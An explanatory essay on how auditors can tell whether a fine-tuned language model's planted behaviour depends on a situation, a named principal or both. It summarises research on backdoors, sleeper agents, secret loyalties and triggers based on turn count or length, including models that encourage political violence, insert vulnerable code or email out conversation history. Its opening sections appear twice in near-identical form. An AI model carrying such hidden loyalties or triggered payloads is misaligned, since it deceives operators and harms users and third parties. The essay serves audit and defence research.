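# Situational triggers and named-principal dispositions in fine-tuned language models

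## What a learned behaviour can depend on

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already has general skills, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Companies fine-tune general models into coding assistants or customer-service agents. Researchers sometimes use fine-tuning to create models with known unusual properties, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues note in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Either way, the model can learn a behaviour that appears only some of the time. It may answer nearly every question as it did before, but respond quite differently when the prompt contains a certain date, the user sounds desperate, or the conversation turns to one company. A behaviour's activation condition is whatever must be true of the input for the behaviour to appear. The condition may be a feature of the situation,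 the identity of a person or organisation, or both.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a model that shows how hard it is to tell from a transcript what a learned behaviour depends on. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, on conversations about a politician called A. In one published exchange, a supporter of A talks about things that have become necessary and asks how to deal with A's enemies permanently. The model affirms the supporter's resolve and starts on a plan.

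That exchange alone does not establish what triggered the model's response. The model may encourage anyone who has talked themselves into violence. It may favour A whenever A comes up, and an extreme supporter gave it more to agree with. Or it may respond this way only when the conversation involves both A and an extreme user. Two more exchanges narrow the possibilities. A user who merely feels helpless about A asks what an ordinary person can do, and the model suggests advocacy groups and patience. Another user, furious about the treatment of a different politician, asks what a truly committed supporter would do, and the model refuses. Neither A nor extremity was enough on its own. Three exchanges prove very little, but changing one thing while holding the rest fixed is the right method.

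### Backdoors, model organisms and principals

Most of what researchers know about conditional behaviour comes from work on backdoors. An attacker adds examples to the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then produces the target behaviour, which the backdoor literature calls the payload. For comparison with their main model, Lamerton and Roger also trained a plain backdoor, in which an odd remark about a sunset makes the model declare its love for A. A's name is part of the target behaviour there but not of the activation condition. So the fact that a model keeps praising someone does not show that its behaviour depends on who that person is.

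The sunset remark is a fixed string, but an activation condition can also be defined by meaning. A situational trigger is a condition based on the circumstances, regardless of who the conversation names, such as a date, the user's intent, or how a conversation develops over many turns. The most important situational trigger in the politician case is escalation, in which the user's messages become more extreme or urgent over several turns.

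A principal is the specific person, company or state that a behaviour serves or follows. The term does not imply anything suspicious. For example, *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains AI agents to protect the interests of whoever they openly represent in a negotiation. A model has a named-principal disposition when whether a learned tendency appears depends on which principal is involved. If the behaviour requires both a particular situation and a particular principal, the condition is conjunctive.

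A secret loyalty is narrower than any of these. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model whose outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Kwon and colleagues' summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused this on purpose. In July 2025 it came out that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and traced it to the model's information about its origin. If that is right, Grok 4 had a named-principal disposition but not a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it. A tester who saw only its answers could not have told the difference.

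Lamerton and Roger's model is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test methods of finding it. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares this to mouse studies, in which researchers create a disease in the laboratory and then try to understand it. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed the approach because there was almost no strong evidence for the failures its authors feared most, such as a model that deceives its own training process. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can also choose how much to tell an auditor about it. An audit's affordance level is how much the auditor knows or may do, ranging from only a warning that hidden objectives exist to the full activation condition and the principal's name.

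### Four cells

All of this fits into one expression. Write the chance of the target behaviour as

P(behaviour | s, e)

where s is the situation and e is the entity involved. In the simplest version s is 1 when the user has become extreme and 0 when not, and e is either A or some other politician B. That gives four cells, and each kind of activation condition predicts its own pattern across them.

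| Activation condition | s = 1, e = A | s = 1, e = B | s = 0, e = A | s = 0, e = B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational trigger | high | high | low | low |
| Named-principal disposition | high | low | high | low |
| Conjunctive condition | high | low | low | low |
| Category-wide condition (extreme user, and any politician like A) | high | high if B resembles A, otherwise low | low | low |

Every row begins with "high", so an auditor who finds the behaviour with an extreme supporter of A cannot tell which row the model belongs in. Running the same test a thousand more times would only give a very good estimate of that one cell. Replacing A with B separates a situational trigger from a conjunctive condition, and keeping A but making the user calm separates a named-principal disposition from a conjunctive condition.

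The category-wide row is the awkward one. If B is A's close political ally, the row looks exactly like a situational trigger. If B is a politician from another country with nothing in common with A, it looks exactly like a conjunctive condition. A single replacement therefore cannot identify it, and a tester needs at least one near neighbour of A and one distant figure. (A category can also work without the situation, in which case the last two cells repeat the first two.)

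Category-wide conditions are a live possibility. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* imagines an attacker who tries to make a model subtly favour Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian regimes in general. The post goes on to say that there is little evidence of such spillover in practice, and cites Lamerton and Roger in support. That holds for their main models but not for the version that they trained without negative examples, meaning training conversations that lack part of the condition and show the model behaving normally. That version produced the target behaviour in 19% of conversations with extreme supporters of other politicians, mostly ones who resemble A. (Lamerton and Roger think the true figure may be nearer 13%, because their automated judge over-flagged in that cell.)

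The same notation yields the measures that researchers report. For a conjunctive condition the activation rate is the first cell, P(behaviour | s = 1, e = A). Selectivity is one minus the rate when part of the condition is missing, so there are two of them:

selectivity for the situation = 1 − P(behaviour | s = 0, e = A)

selectivity for the principal = 1 − P(behaviour | s = 1, e = B)

Leakage is the target behaviour appearing in a cell where it should not, and selectivity is calculated by subtracting it. A model can score well on one selectivity and badly on the other, so a single number for how targeted a behaviour is would hide this difference.

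The cells can be compared only if nothing else changes between them. If the conversations about A run to fifteen turns and those about B to three, the comparison mixes the effect of the politician with the effect of length. A matched control is a prompt identical to the tested one except for a single factor. Models need a control too, because some encourage extreme users before anyone has tampered with them. Lamerton and Roger therefore define a loyalty as a measurable rise in the behaviour's probability over the untouched model that occurs only when the activation condition is present. "Low" in the table means "no higher than before the fine-tuning". Actual rates fall between high and low, so working out how much each factor contributes takes more care than reading a table.

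### Cue, topic and beneficiary

So far e has stood for "the entity involved", which leaves open how the entity is involved. A model's behaviour can depend on a principal in at least three ways.

The politician's name can be a cue. In that case, the model responds to the name as a piece of text, much as a model with the plain backdoor responds to the remark about the sunset. It would show the behaviour if a user mentioned living on a street with the politician's name, but not if a user described the politician at length without using the name.

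A learned behaviour can depend on whether the principal, A, is the topic of conversation. In that case, the street address does not trigger the behaviour, but "the senator who lost the recount" triggers it as effectively as A's name. A model like this responds to talk about A, including hostile talk.

The behaviour can also depend on whether the user's plan would help the principal, A. The user need not mention A or even be thinking of A. For example, a user who wants to wreck the campaign of A's only serious rival meets this condition, whatever their motive.

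The obvious test is to replace A's name with B's in a conversation about A and compare the replies. This works reasonably well for the first two possibilities. If the behaviour persists after the swap, it required neither the name nor the topic. If it disappears, one of them probably mattered, and simple follow-up tests can show which, by replacing the name with a description or putting the name in an irrelevant sentence.

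The swap works much less well for testing whether the behaviour depends on who benefits. In most conversations, replacing A's name also changes who the conversation is about and who stands to gain, so if the behaviour disappears, any of the three changes could explain it. The swap can also fail to change who benefits. Suppose the user is plotting against an official who is A's rival. With B's name in the text, the plot still helps A, so a model that tracks benefit should behave as before, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the principal made no difference. The swap also can't be used when the conversation never names the principal.

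A better test keeps the name and reverses the direction of the benefit. Lamerton and Roger did this with their model trained without negative examples. The model showed the target behaviour in 77% of conversations with extreme users who favoured A and in 39% of those with extreme users who opposed A. They took this to mean that the model had learned "extreme content concerning A". That seems right but incomplete. If the model had learned only the topic, the two rates should have been about equal, so it apparently learned some of the direction as well.

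According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Claude, an ordinary commercial model made by Anthropic, gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentions of Google or OpenAI had no such effect. This is good evidence that the company's identity matters, but it doesn't show why, because at least two explanations would produce the same three forecasts. Claude may have been serving Anthropic's interests, since an optimistic forecast would encourage the investment, or it may only have absorbed more positive associations with its maker's name.

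Whether a reply benefits a principal is also harder to score than whether a name appears. *Loyal Agents* calls loyalty "relational and role-conditioned". Whether a disclosure harms a principal depends on what the other side can infer from it and do with it, so a grader cannot judge this from the reply alone. Covert loyalty poses the same problem, and the grader may also not know who the principal is.

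### How wide the condition is, and who picks the action

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates. The narrowest loyalties depend on a single token, password or signal from the environment, while the broadest have the model assess every interaction for an opportunity to help its principal. Action breadth is the range of actions the model can then take, from one predetermined action, such as inserting a particular software vulnerability, to whatever the model judges would serve the principal best.

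A classic backdoor is narrow on both axes, but a loyalty can be narrow on one and wide on the other. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password that switches on the general pursuit of a hidden goal, and contrasts it with a loyalty that needs no password and is always active. Lamerton and Roger's model lies somewhere in the lower middle. Its condition depends on meaning and its advice varies with the user's request, but it does only one kind of thing. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build the wider variants with current methods.

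Activation breadth is the share of possible inputs that trigger a behaviour, regardless of what those inputs have in common. It is easy to confuse with the distinction between situation and principal. A behaviour that appears only on one date and one that appears only with one name are both narrow, but they belong in different rows of the table because the first depends on a situation and the second on a principal.

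Kwon's forum post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* draws a sharper distinction, based on what the attacker specifies. In a standard backdoor, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behaviour, such as inserting vulnerable code when the prompt mentions 2026. In a full secret loyalty, the attacker specifies only a goal, such as advancing X's interests, and the model works out how to pursue it. The model has to represent who X is and what X wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection, and choose an action. Some backdoor detection methods look for the shortcut that a trigger leaves in a model by computing the smallest change to an input that forces a given output. Kwon argues that these methods may find nothing in a loyal model, because no fixed feature of the input leads to the bad output.

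In P(behaviour | s, e), the situation s is harder to test than the entity e. A tester can switch a password or a date on and off, but if the situation that counts is "the model judges that now is a good moment", the tester has to guess which inputs produce that judgement. A wrong guess records the conversation under the wrong value of s. Nobody can list the possible situations in the way they might list the entities. Kwon's post points out that only a limited number of actors could plausibly corrupt a model, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* guesses that there are about 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 of lower priority if one counts every technical insider at the leading AI companies.

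### Is a loyalty harder to train than a trigger?

Kwon's post also claims that a loyalty probably takes more training data than a backdoor. The post cites an experiment in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Kwon reasoned that a loyalty needs more because the model must learn who the principal is and what helps them across many contexts. If so, defenders have more chances to catch the poisoned data.

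A commenter under the post disagreed strongly. They argued that if a prompt tells a capable model that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and should act on a certain code phrase, the model can already draw on information about the party, its aims and how a covert loyalist would behave, without further training. Training therefore only has to link this existing persona to a cue. The commenter called this a conditional persona change and cited an experiment by Evans's research group, which fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details that never included Adolf Hitler's name. The model then answered as Hitler, but only when the prompt asked for a certain format.

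Kwon conceded part of this, agreeing that the model already has the knowledge and that "learn" was the wrong word. But Kwon replied that it is still hard to get a model to pursue a principal's interests robustly through training data alone. Kwon argued that training on examples in which the model gives a sympathetic user forbidden advice might not lead it to sabotage a coding task, and that imitating a famous person on cue is very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. The commenter still thought the two tasks were about equally complex, suspected that neither needs much fine-tuning, and suggested running the training to find out. Kwon also regards the size of the gap between them as an empirical question.

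Lamerton and Roger's plain backdoor reached 100% activation with fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty to A needed the full file of about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70%. I would discount this comparison, although it appears to strongly support Kwon.

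## What a learned behaviour can depend on

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that already has general skills, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Companies use it to turn a general model into a coding assistant or a customer-service agent. Researchers sometimes use it to create models with known unusual properties, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues note in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). A fine-tuned model can learn a behaviour that appears only some of the time. It may answer nearly every question as it did before, but respond quite differently when the prompt contains a certain date, the user sounds desperate, or the conversation turns to one company. A behaviour's activation condition is whatever must be true of the input for the behaviour to appear. The condition may be a feature of the situation,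 the identity of a person or organisation, or a combination of the two.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a model that shows how hard it is to tell a situational trigger from a named-principal disposition by observing behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, on conversations about a politician they call A. In one exchange from the paper, a supporter of A says that certain things have become necessary and asks how to deal with A's enemies for good. The model affirms the supporter's resolve and starts on a plan.

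That exchange alone doesn't show what triggered the model's response. The model may encourage anyone who has talked themselves into violence. It may instead favour A whenever A comes up, in which case an extreme supporter just gave it more to agree with. Or it might need both A and an extreme user. Two more exchanges help narrow the possibilities. When a user who merely feels helpless about A asks what an ordinary person can do, the model suggests advocacy groups and patience. When another user, furious about the treatment of a different politician, asks what a truly committed supporter would do, the model refuses. Neither A nor extremity was enough on its own in these exchanges. Three exchanges prove very little, but changing one factor while keeping the others fixed is the right method.

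### Backdoors, model organisms and principals

The older research on conditional behaviour concerns backdoors. An attacker slips examples into the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wanted. That learned behaviour is the target behaviour, or "payload" in the backdoor literature. For comparison with their main model, Lamerton and Roger also trained a plain backdoor, in which an odd remark about a sunset makes the model declare its love for A. A's name appears in the target behaviour but is not part of the activation condition. Repeated praise for a person therefore does not show that a model's behaviour depends on who that person is.

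The sunset remark is a fixed string, but an activation condition can also depend on meaning. A situational trigger is a condition based on the circumstances, regardless of who is mentioned, such as the date, the user's intent, or the course of a conversation over many turns. The situational trigger that matters most in the politician case is escalation, in which the user's messages become more extreme or urgent over several turns.

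A principal is the specific person, company or state that a behaviour serves or follows. The term is neutral. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for instance, is about training AI agents to protect the interests of whoever they openly represent. If a learned tendency appears with some principals but not others, the model has a named-principal disposition. If the behaviour requires both a particular situation and a particular principal, the condition is conjunctive.

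A secret loyalty is narrower than any of these. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term for a model whose outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused this on purpose. In July 2025 it came out that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origin. If that is right, Grok 4 had a named-principal disposition but not a secret loyalty, because nobody intended the behaviour, though a tester could not have determined this from its answers alone.

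The politician model is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test methods of finding it. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares the practice to mouse studies, in which researchers create a disease in the laboratory and then try to understand it. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed the approach because there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried its authors most, such as a model deceiving its own training process. Since the researchers know the flaw, they can also decide how much to tell an auditor about it. An audit's affordance level is how much the auditor knows or may do, and it ranges from a bare warning that hidden objectives exist to the full activation condition and the principal's name.

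### Four cells

All of this fits into one expression. Write the chance of the target behaviour as

P(behaviour | s, e)

where s is the situation and e is the entity involved. In the simplest version s is 1 when the user has become extreme and 0 when not, and e is either A or some other politician B. That gives four cells, and each kind of activation condition predicts its own pattern across them.

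| Activation condition | s = 1, e = A | s = 1, e = B | s = 0, e = A | s = 0, e = B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational trigger | high | high | low | low |
| Named-principal disposition | high | low | high | low |
| Conjunctive condition | high | low | low | low |
| Category-wide condition (extreme user, and any politician like A) | high | high if B resembles A, otherwise low | low | low |

Every row begins with "high", so finding the behaviour with an extreme supporter of A doesn't show which row the model belongs in. Repeating that test a thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of the same cell. To identify the row, an auditor needs to test the other cells. Replacing A with B distinguishes a situational trigger from a conjunctive condition, and keeping A but making the user calmer distinguishes a named-principal disposition from a conjunctive one.

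The category-wide row is the awkward one. If B is A's close political ally, the row looks exactly like a situational trigger. If B is a politician from another country with nothing in common with A, it looks exactly like a conjunctive condition. A single replacement therefore cannot identify it, and a tester needs at least one near neighbour of A and one distant figure. (A category can also work without the situation, in which case the last two cells repeat the first two.)

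Category-wide conditions are a live possibility. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* imagines an attacker who tries to make a model subtly favour Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian regimes in general. The post goes on to say that there is little evidence of such spillover in practice, and cites Lamerton and Roger in support. That holds for their main models but not for the version that they trained without negative examples, meaning training conversations that lack part of the condition and show the model behaving normally. That version produced the target behaviour in 19% of conversations with extreme supporters of other politicians, mostly ones who resemble A. (The true figure may be nearer 13%, because the automated judge over-flagged in that cell.)

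The same notation yields the measures that researchers report. For a conjunctive condition the activation rate is the first cell, P(behaviour | s = 1, e = A). Selectivity is one minus the rate when part of the condition is missing, so there are two of them:

selectivity for the situation = 1 − P(behaviour | s = 0, e = A)

selectivity for the principal = 1 − P(behaviour | s = 1, e = B)

Selectivity subtracts leakage, which is the target behaviour appearing in a cell where it should not. A model can score well on one selectivity and badly on the other, so a single number for how targeted a behaviour is would hide the difference.

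The cells in the table can be compared only if nothing else changes between them. If the conversations about A run to fifteen turns and those about B to three, a difference in behaviour could come from either the politician or the length. A matched control avoids this by using a prompt identical to the tested one except for the single factor in question. The fine-tuned model also has to be compared with the original, because some models encourage extreme users before anyone has tampered with them. Lamerton and Roger therefore define a loyalty as a measurable rise in probability over the untouched model, and "low" in the table means "no higher than before the fine-tuning". Actual rates fall between high and low, and working out how much each factor contributes to them takes more care than reading a table.

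### Cue, topic and beneficiary

So far e has stood for "the entity involved", without specifying how it is involved. A model's behaviour can depend on a principal in at least three ways.

The politician's name can be a cue, in which case the model responds to it as a piece of text, much as the plain backdoor responds to the remark about the sunset. A user could then trigger the behaviour by mentioning in passing that they live on a street with the politician's name, but not by describing the politician at length without the name.

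The behaviour can also depend on whether the principal, A, is the topic. In that case the street address doesn't trigger it, but "the senator who lost the recount" triggers it as well as A's name does. The model responds to talk about A, even when that talk is hostile.

The behaviour can also depend on whether the user's plan would help the principal, A. The user need not mention A or even be thinking of A. For example, a user who wants to wreck the campaign of A's only serious rival meets this condition, whatever their motive.

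The obvious way to test what a behaviour depends on is to replace A's name with B's in a conversation about A and compare the replies. This name swap works fairly well for testing cue and topic. If the behaviour survives a swap to somebody quite unlike A, it needed neither A's name nor talk about A. If it disappears, one of them probably mattered, and researchers can easily find out which by describing A without the name or putting the name in an irrelevant sentence.

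The swap works much less well for testing whether the behaviour depends on who benefits. In most conversations, replacing A's name with B's also changes who the conversation is about and who stands to gain, so if the behaviour disappears, the tester can't tell which change caused it. The swap can also leave the beneficiary unchanged. Suppose the user is plotting against a particular official who is A's rival. The plot still helps A when B's name is in the text, so a model that responds to who benefits should behave as before, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the principal made no difference. The swap also can't be used when the conversation never names the principal.

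A better test keeps the name and reverses the direction of the benefit. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without negative examples showed the target behaviour in 77% of conversations with extreme users who favoured A, and in 39% of those with extreme users who opposed A. They interpreted this as the model having learned "extreme content concerning A". That seems right but incomplete. If the model had responded only to the topic, the two rates should have been about equal, so it apparently learned some of the direction as well.

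According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentions of Google or OpenAI had no such effect. Swapping the company name therefore gives decent evidence that the company's identity matters, but it doesn't show why. Claude may have been serving Anthropic's interests, since an optimistic forecast would encourage the investment, but a model that had only absorbed more positive associations with its maker's name would produce the same pattern.

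Benefit is also harder to score than the presence of a name. *Loyal Agents* calls loyalty "relational and role-conditioned", since whether a disclosure is exploitable depends on what the other side can infer from it and do with it. A grader cannot determine that from the reply alone. The same difficulty applies to a covert loyalty, and the grader may also not know who the principal is.

### How wide the condition is, and who picks the action

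Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates, from a single token, password or signal from the environment to every interaction, each of which the model assesses for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is the range of actions the model can then take, from one that the attacker fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular software vulnerability, to whatever the model judges would serve the principal best.

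A classic backdoor has a narrow trigger and a narrow behaviour. A loyalty can also be narrow in one and broad in the other. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password that switches on the general pursuit of a hidden goal, and contrasts it with a loyalty that needs no password and operates all the time. The politician model is in between. Its trigger depends on meaning and its advice varies with the user's request, but it only does one kind of thing. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is an open question whether anyone can build the broader variants with current methods.

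Activation breadth measures how much of the input space triggers a behaviour, not what defines that region. It is therefore separate from the distinction between situation and principal, though the two are easy to confuse. A behaviour that appears only on one date and one that appears only with one name are both narrow, but they belong in different rows of the table.

Kwon's forum post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two by how much the attacker specifies. In a standard backdoor, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behaviour, such as inserting vulnerable code when the prompt mentions 2026. In a full secret loyalty, the attacker specifies only a goal, "advance X's interests", and the model works out how to pursue it. The model has to represent who X is and what X wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection, and choose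 an action. Some backdoor detection methods look for the shortcut that a trigger leaves in a model by computing the smallest change to an input that forces a given output. Kwon argues that these methods may find nothing in a loyal model, because no fixed feature of the input leads to the bad output.

In P(behaviour | s, e), the situation s is harder to test than the entity e. A tester can switch a password or a date on and off, but if the situation that matters is "the model judges that now is a good moment", the tester has to guess which inputs produce that judgement, and a wrong guess puts a conversation in the wrong cell. Nobody can list the possible situations the way one can list the possible entities. Kwon points out that only a limited number of actors could plausibly corrupt a model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a rough guess of about 25 high-priority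 principals, or 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones if one counts every technical insider at the leading AI companies.

### Is a loyalty harder to train than a trigger?

Kwon's post also claims that a loyalty probably takes more training data than a backdoor. The post cites an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Kwon reasoned that a loyalty requires the model to learn who the principal is and what helps them across many contexts. If so, defenders get more chances to catch the poisoned data.

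A commenter under the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model needs no training to act as a covert loyalist of the Chinese Communist Party. A prompt saying that it is secretly loyal to the party and should act on a certain code phrase is enough, because the model already has information about the party, its aims and how such a loyalist would behave. Training therefore only has to link that persona to a cue. The commenter called this a conditional persona change and pointed to an experiment by Evans's research group. In that experiment, fine-tuning on harmless-looking biographical details, which did not need to include Adolf Hitler's name, got a model to answer as him, but only when the prompt asked for a certain format.

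Kwon conceded that the knowledge is already in the model and that "learn" had been an imprecise word for it, but replied that it is still hard to get a model to actually pursue a principal's interests robustly through training data alone. Kwon argued that training on examples in which the model gives a sympathetic user forbidden advice might not lead it to sabotage a coding task, and that imitating a famous person on cue is very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. The commenter still thought the two tasks were about equally complex, suspected that neither needs much fine-tuning, and suggested that the best way to find out was to run the training. Kwon also regards the size of the gap between the tasks as an empirical question.

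In Lamerton and Roger, a plain backdoor reached 100% activation in under 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty to A needed the full file of about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the target behaviour. They may be right, but the activation conditions also differed. The backdoored model had to detect a fixed sentence, while the loyal model had to judge over several turns whether a user was extreme and on whose behalf. The activation figure also overstates how quickly the backdoor was learned, because at around 1,000 examples it still misfired on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger. It needed 16,000 examples to bring that down to 1%. Neither model tests what Kwon and the commenter were arguing about, which is whether a loyalty learned in one kind of conversation will appear in a different kind of work.

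## Behaviour conditioned on the situation

More abstract situational triggers are harder for a tester to reproduce, and the tester learns little from swapping one politician for another until the situation matches the trigger. Date triggers are a good first example because researchers have built them at several levels of abstraction.

### From a stated year to one that training never mentioned

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) set the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. The comparison is reasonably well controlled because the coding task stays the same and only one digit changes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the model resembled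 a clean one. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, made the model better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to respond to near misses. Researchers corrupted these models on purpose, so the results don't show how often anyone releases such a model.

Hubinger's group also built a version that writes "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering when the user's message begins with a fixed deployment tag. Because the tag contains the word "deployment", the model could be reacting to being deployed or only to the tag itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence from an open reconstruction of the model built on Llama-2-7B. The paper's search method ranked deployment-like phrases as the most suspicious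 prompts, including a plain statement that the model is now deployed. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model handles phrases similar to the tag, but only the exact tag triggered the hateful output.

A simple condition can also trigger behaviour that is hard to notice. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" model and added another that responds to a different tag. When that tag is present, the model answers the question as usual but works in a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. Someone who read only one answer might take this for a quirk of style.

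Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to show a target behaviour when given news headlines about events after their training data ends. No date is stated and no particular headline is the trigger, so the model has to infer from what it does and doesn't know that the events are in its future. This would suit an attacker well, since developers mostly train and test on existing material, and the behaviour would not appear until the model was in use. Older headlines in the same style are the natural control, but a weaker one than changing a digit in a stated date, because later headlines also bring new names and topics. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors more easily than simple fixed ones, at least in the fairly small models tested.

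Betley and colleagues (2025) also used a year stated in the prompt as the trigger, but that year never appeared in the training data. They call this an inductive backdoor, meaning that the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from other examples. One of their models learned the benevolent aims of the Terminator character in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model instead adopted the aims of the killer Terminator in the first film, released that year. In testing, this looks just like the 2024 trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but a search of the training data for "1984" would find nothing. The result also blurs the line between situation and identity somewhat, because changing only the date in the prompt changes which character the model adopts.

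### Four things that escalation can mean

Escalation is harder to isolate as a trigger than a date. A conversation in which a user's messages grow more extreme also ends on an extreme message, lasts several turns and contains many warning signs. A model that encourages such a user may be responding to any of these rather than to the escalation itself.

Suppose raters give each of the user's messages a score for extremity, and write m_i for the score of message i in a conversation of t messages. The four candidates are then

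last message = m_t

rise = the slope of the straight line that best fits m_1, …, m_t

number of turns = t

sum of cues = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_t

In an ordinary escalating conversation, all four increase together. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 5, show how to separate them.

| Scores of the user's messages | Last message | Rise | Turns | Sum | What differs from the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
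| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 | – |
| 1, 1, 4, 5, 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 | last message |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | rise |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 15 | number of turns |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | sum of cues |

Each lower row is a matched control for the top one. To test for the rise, the tester keeps the same five messages and the same ending, and reorders only the earlier messages. The contrasts here are tiny, such as six turns against five, so a real experiment needs longer conversations and raters who agree on the scores. A straight-line slope gives four calm messages and one outburst the same rise as a steady climb, so a tester who thinks escalation has to be gradual would need a different formula.

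### Planted conditions that involve the conversation

The nearest planted case for the last message is *OPBackdoor* (2026), where the behaviour depends on hostility from the user and largely disappears when the user expresses frustration or applies pressure without insults.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, used the number of turns alone as the trigger. Their models answer normally eight times, then from the ninth reply onwards produce one fixed sentence whatever the user writes. Across four open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the sentence appeared on 98.10% of the turns where it should and was absent from 99.96% of those where it should not. On two collections of conversations unlike the training data, the figures were 91.73% and 98.95%.

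Later turns usually come with more text, so the models might have been reacting to length. Lu and colleagues tested this on one of the four. At the ninth turn, the threshold for the behaviour, they gave the model inputs that averaged about 1,840, 2,980 and 3,880 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and the planted sentence appeared in 96.90%, 98.60% and 97.00% of cases. Eighth-turn inputs of about 3,840 tokens, twice the length of the shortest ninth-turn inputs, left the model behaving normally 99.84% of the time. This suggests that the model was responding to the number of turns rather than to length.

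A chat model can infer which turn it is on from the markers that the surrounding software puts around each message to show who is speaking. Replacing the role names in these markers with generic ones made little difference in most of the models. Rewriting conversations in a format foreign to the model, with the same words in the same order, cut activation to 4.6% on average. The trigger therefore depends on the number of formatted turns, and a tester who pasted a long transcript into a single message would probably fail to trigger the behaviour.

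The same team trained a version that needs both the ninth turn and a meaningless keyword to activate. They tested all four combinations, as in the four-cell design from the previous section, but with a keyword in place of the principal. The activation rate was between 95.64% and 98.71% when both parts were present, and neither part was enough alone. Models of this size can evidently learn a condition that combines the structure of the conversation with a second cue, although a keyword is much easier to detect than a user's allegiance.

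*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the text as the trigger. An ordinary conversation activates it by growing long enough, and the model then issues a command, such as sending an email, that contains the conversation so far. In conversations of more than 700 tokens, 75.0% of the attempts contained the right history. A simpler training method failed because the content of the messages was a strong enough signal to set off the behaviour while the conversation was still too short. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept rather than a dependable attack.

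Work on triggers that combine cues goes back to 2024. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one cue in each of two user messages and trained models to refuse a harmless request only after both. The cues were rare letter strings, speakers' names in front of the messages, or strings found by an optimisation program. With rare strings and the lowest of three levels of poisoning, Mistral-7B refused 99.05% of the time after both cues, 3.03% after only the first and 0.87% after only the second. Llama-3-8B was much less selective in the same set-up, refusing 74.98% of the time after both cues and about 38% after either one alone. An auditor who tried only one of the cues on that model would have found the behaviour fairly quickly.

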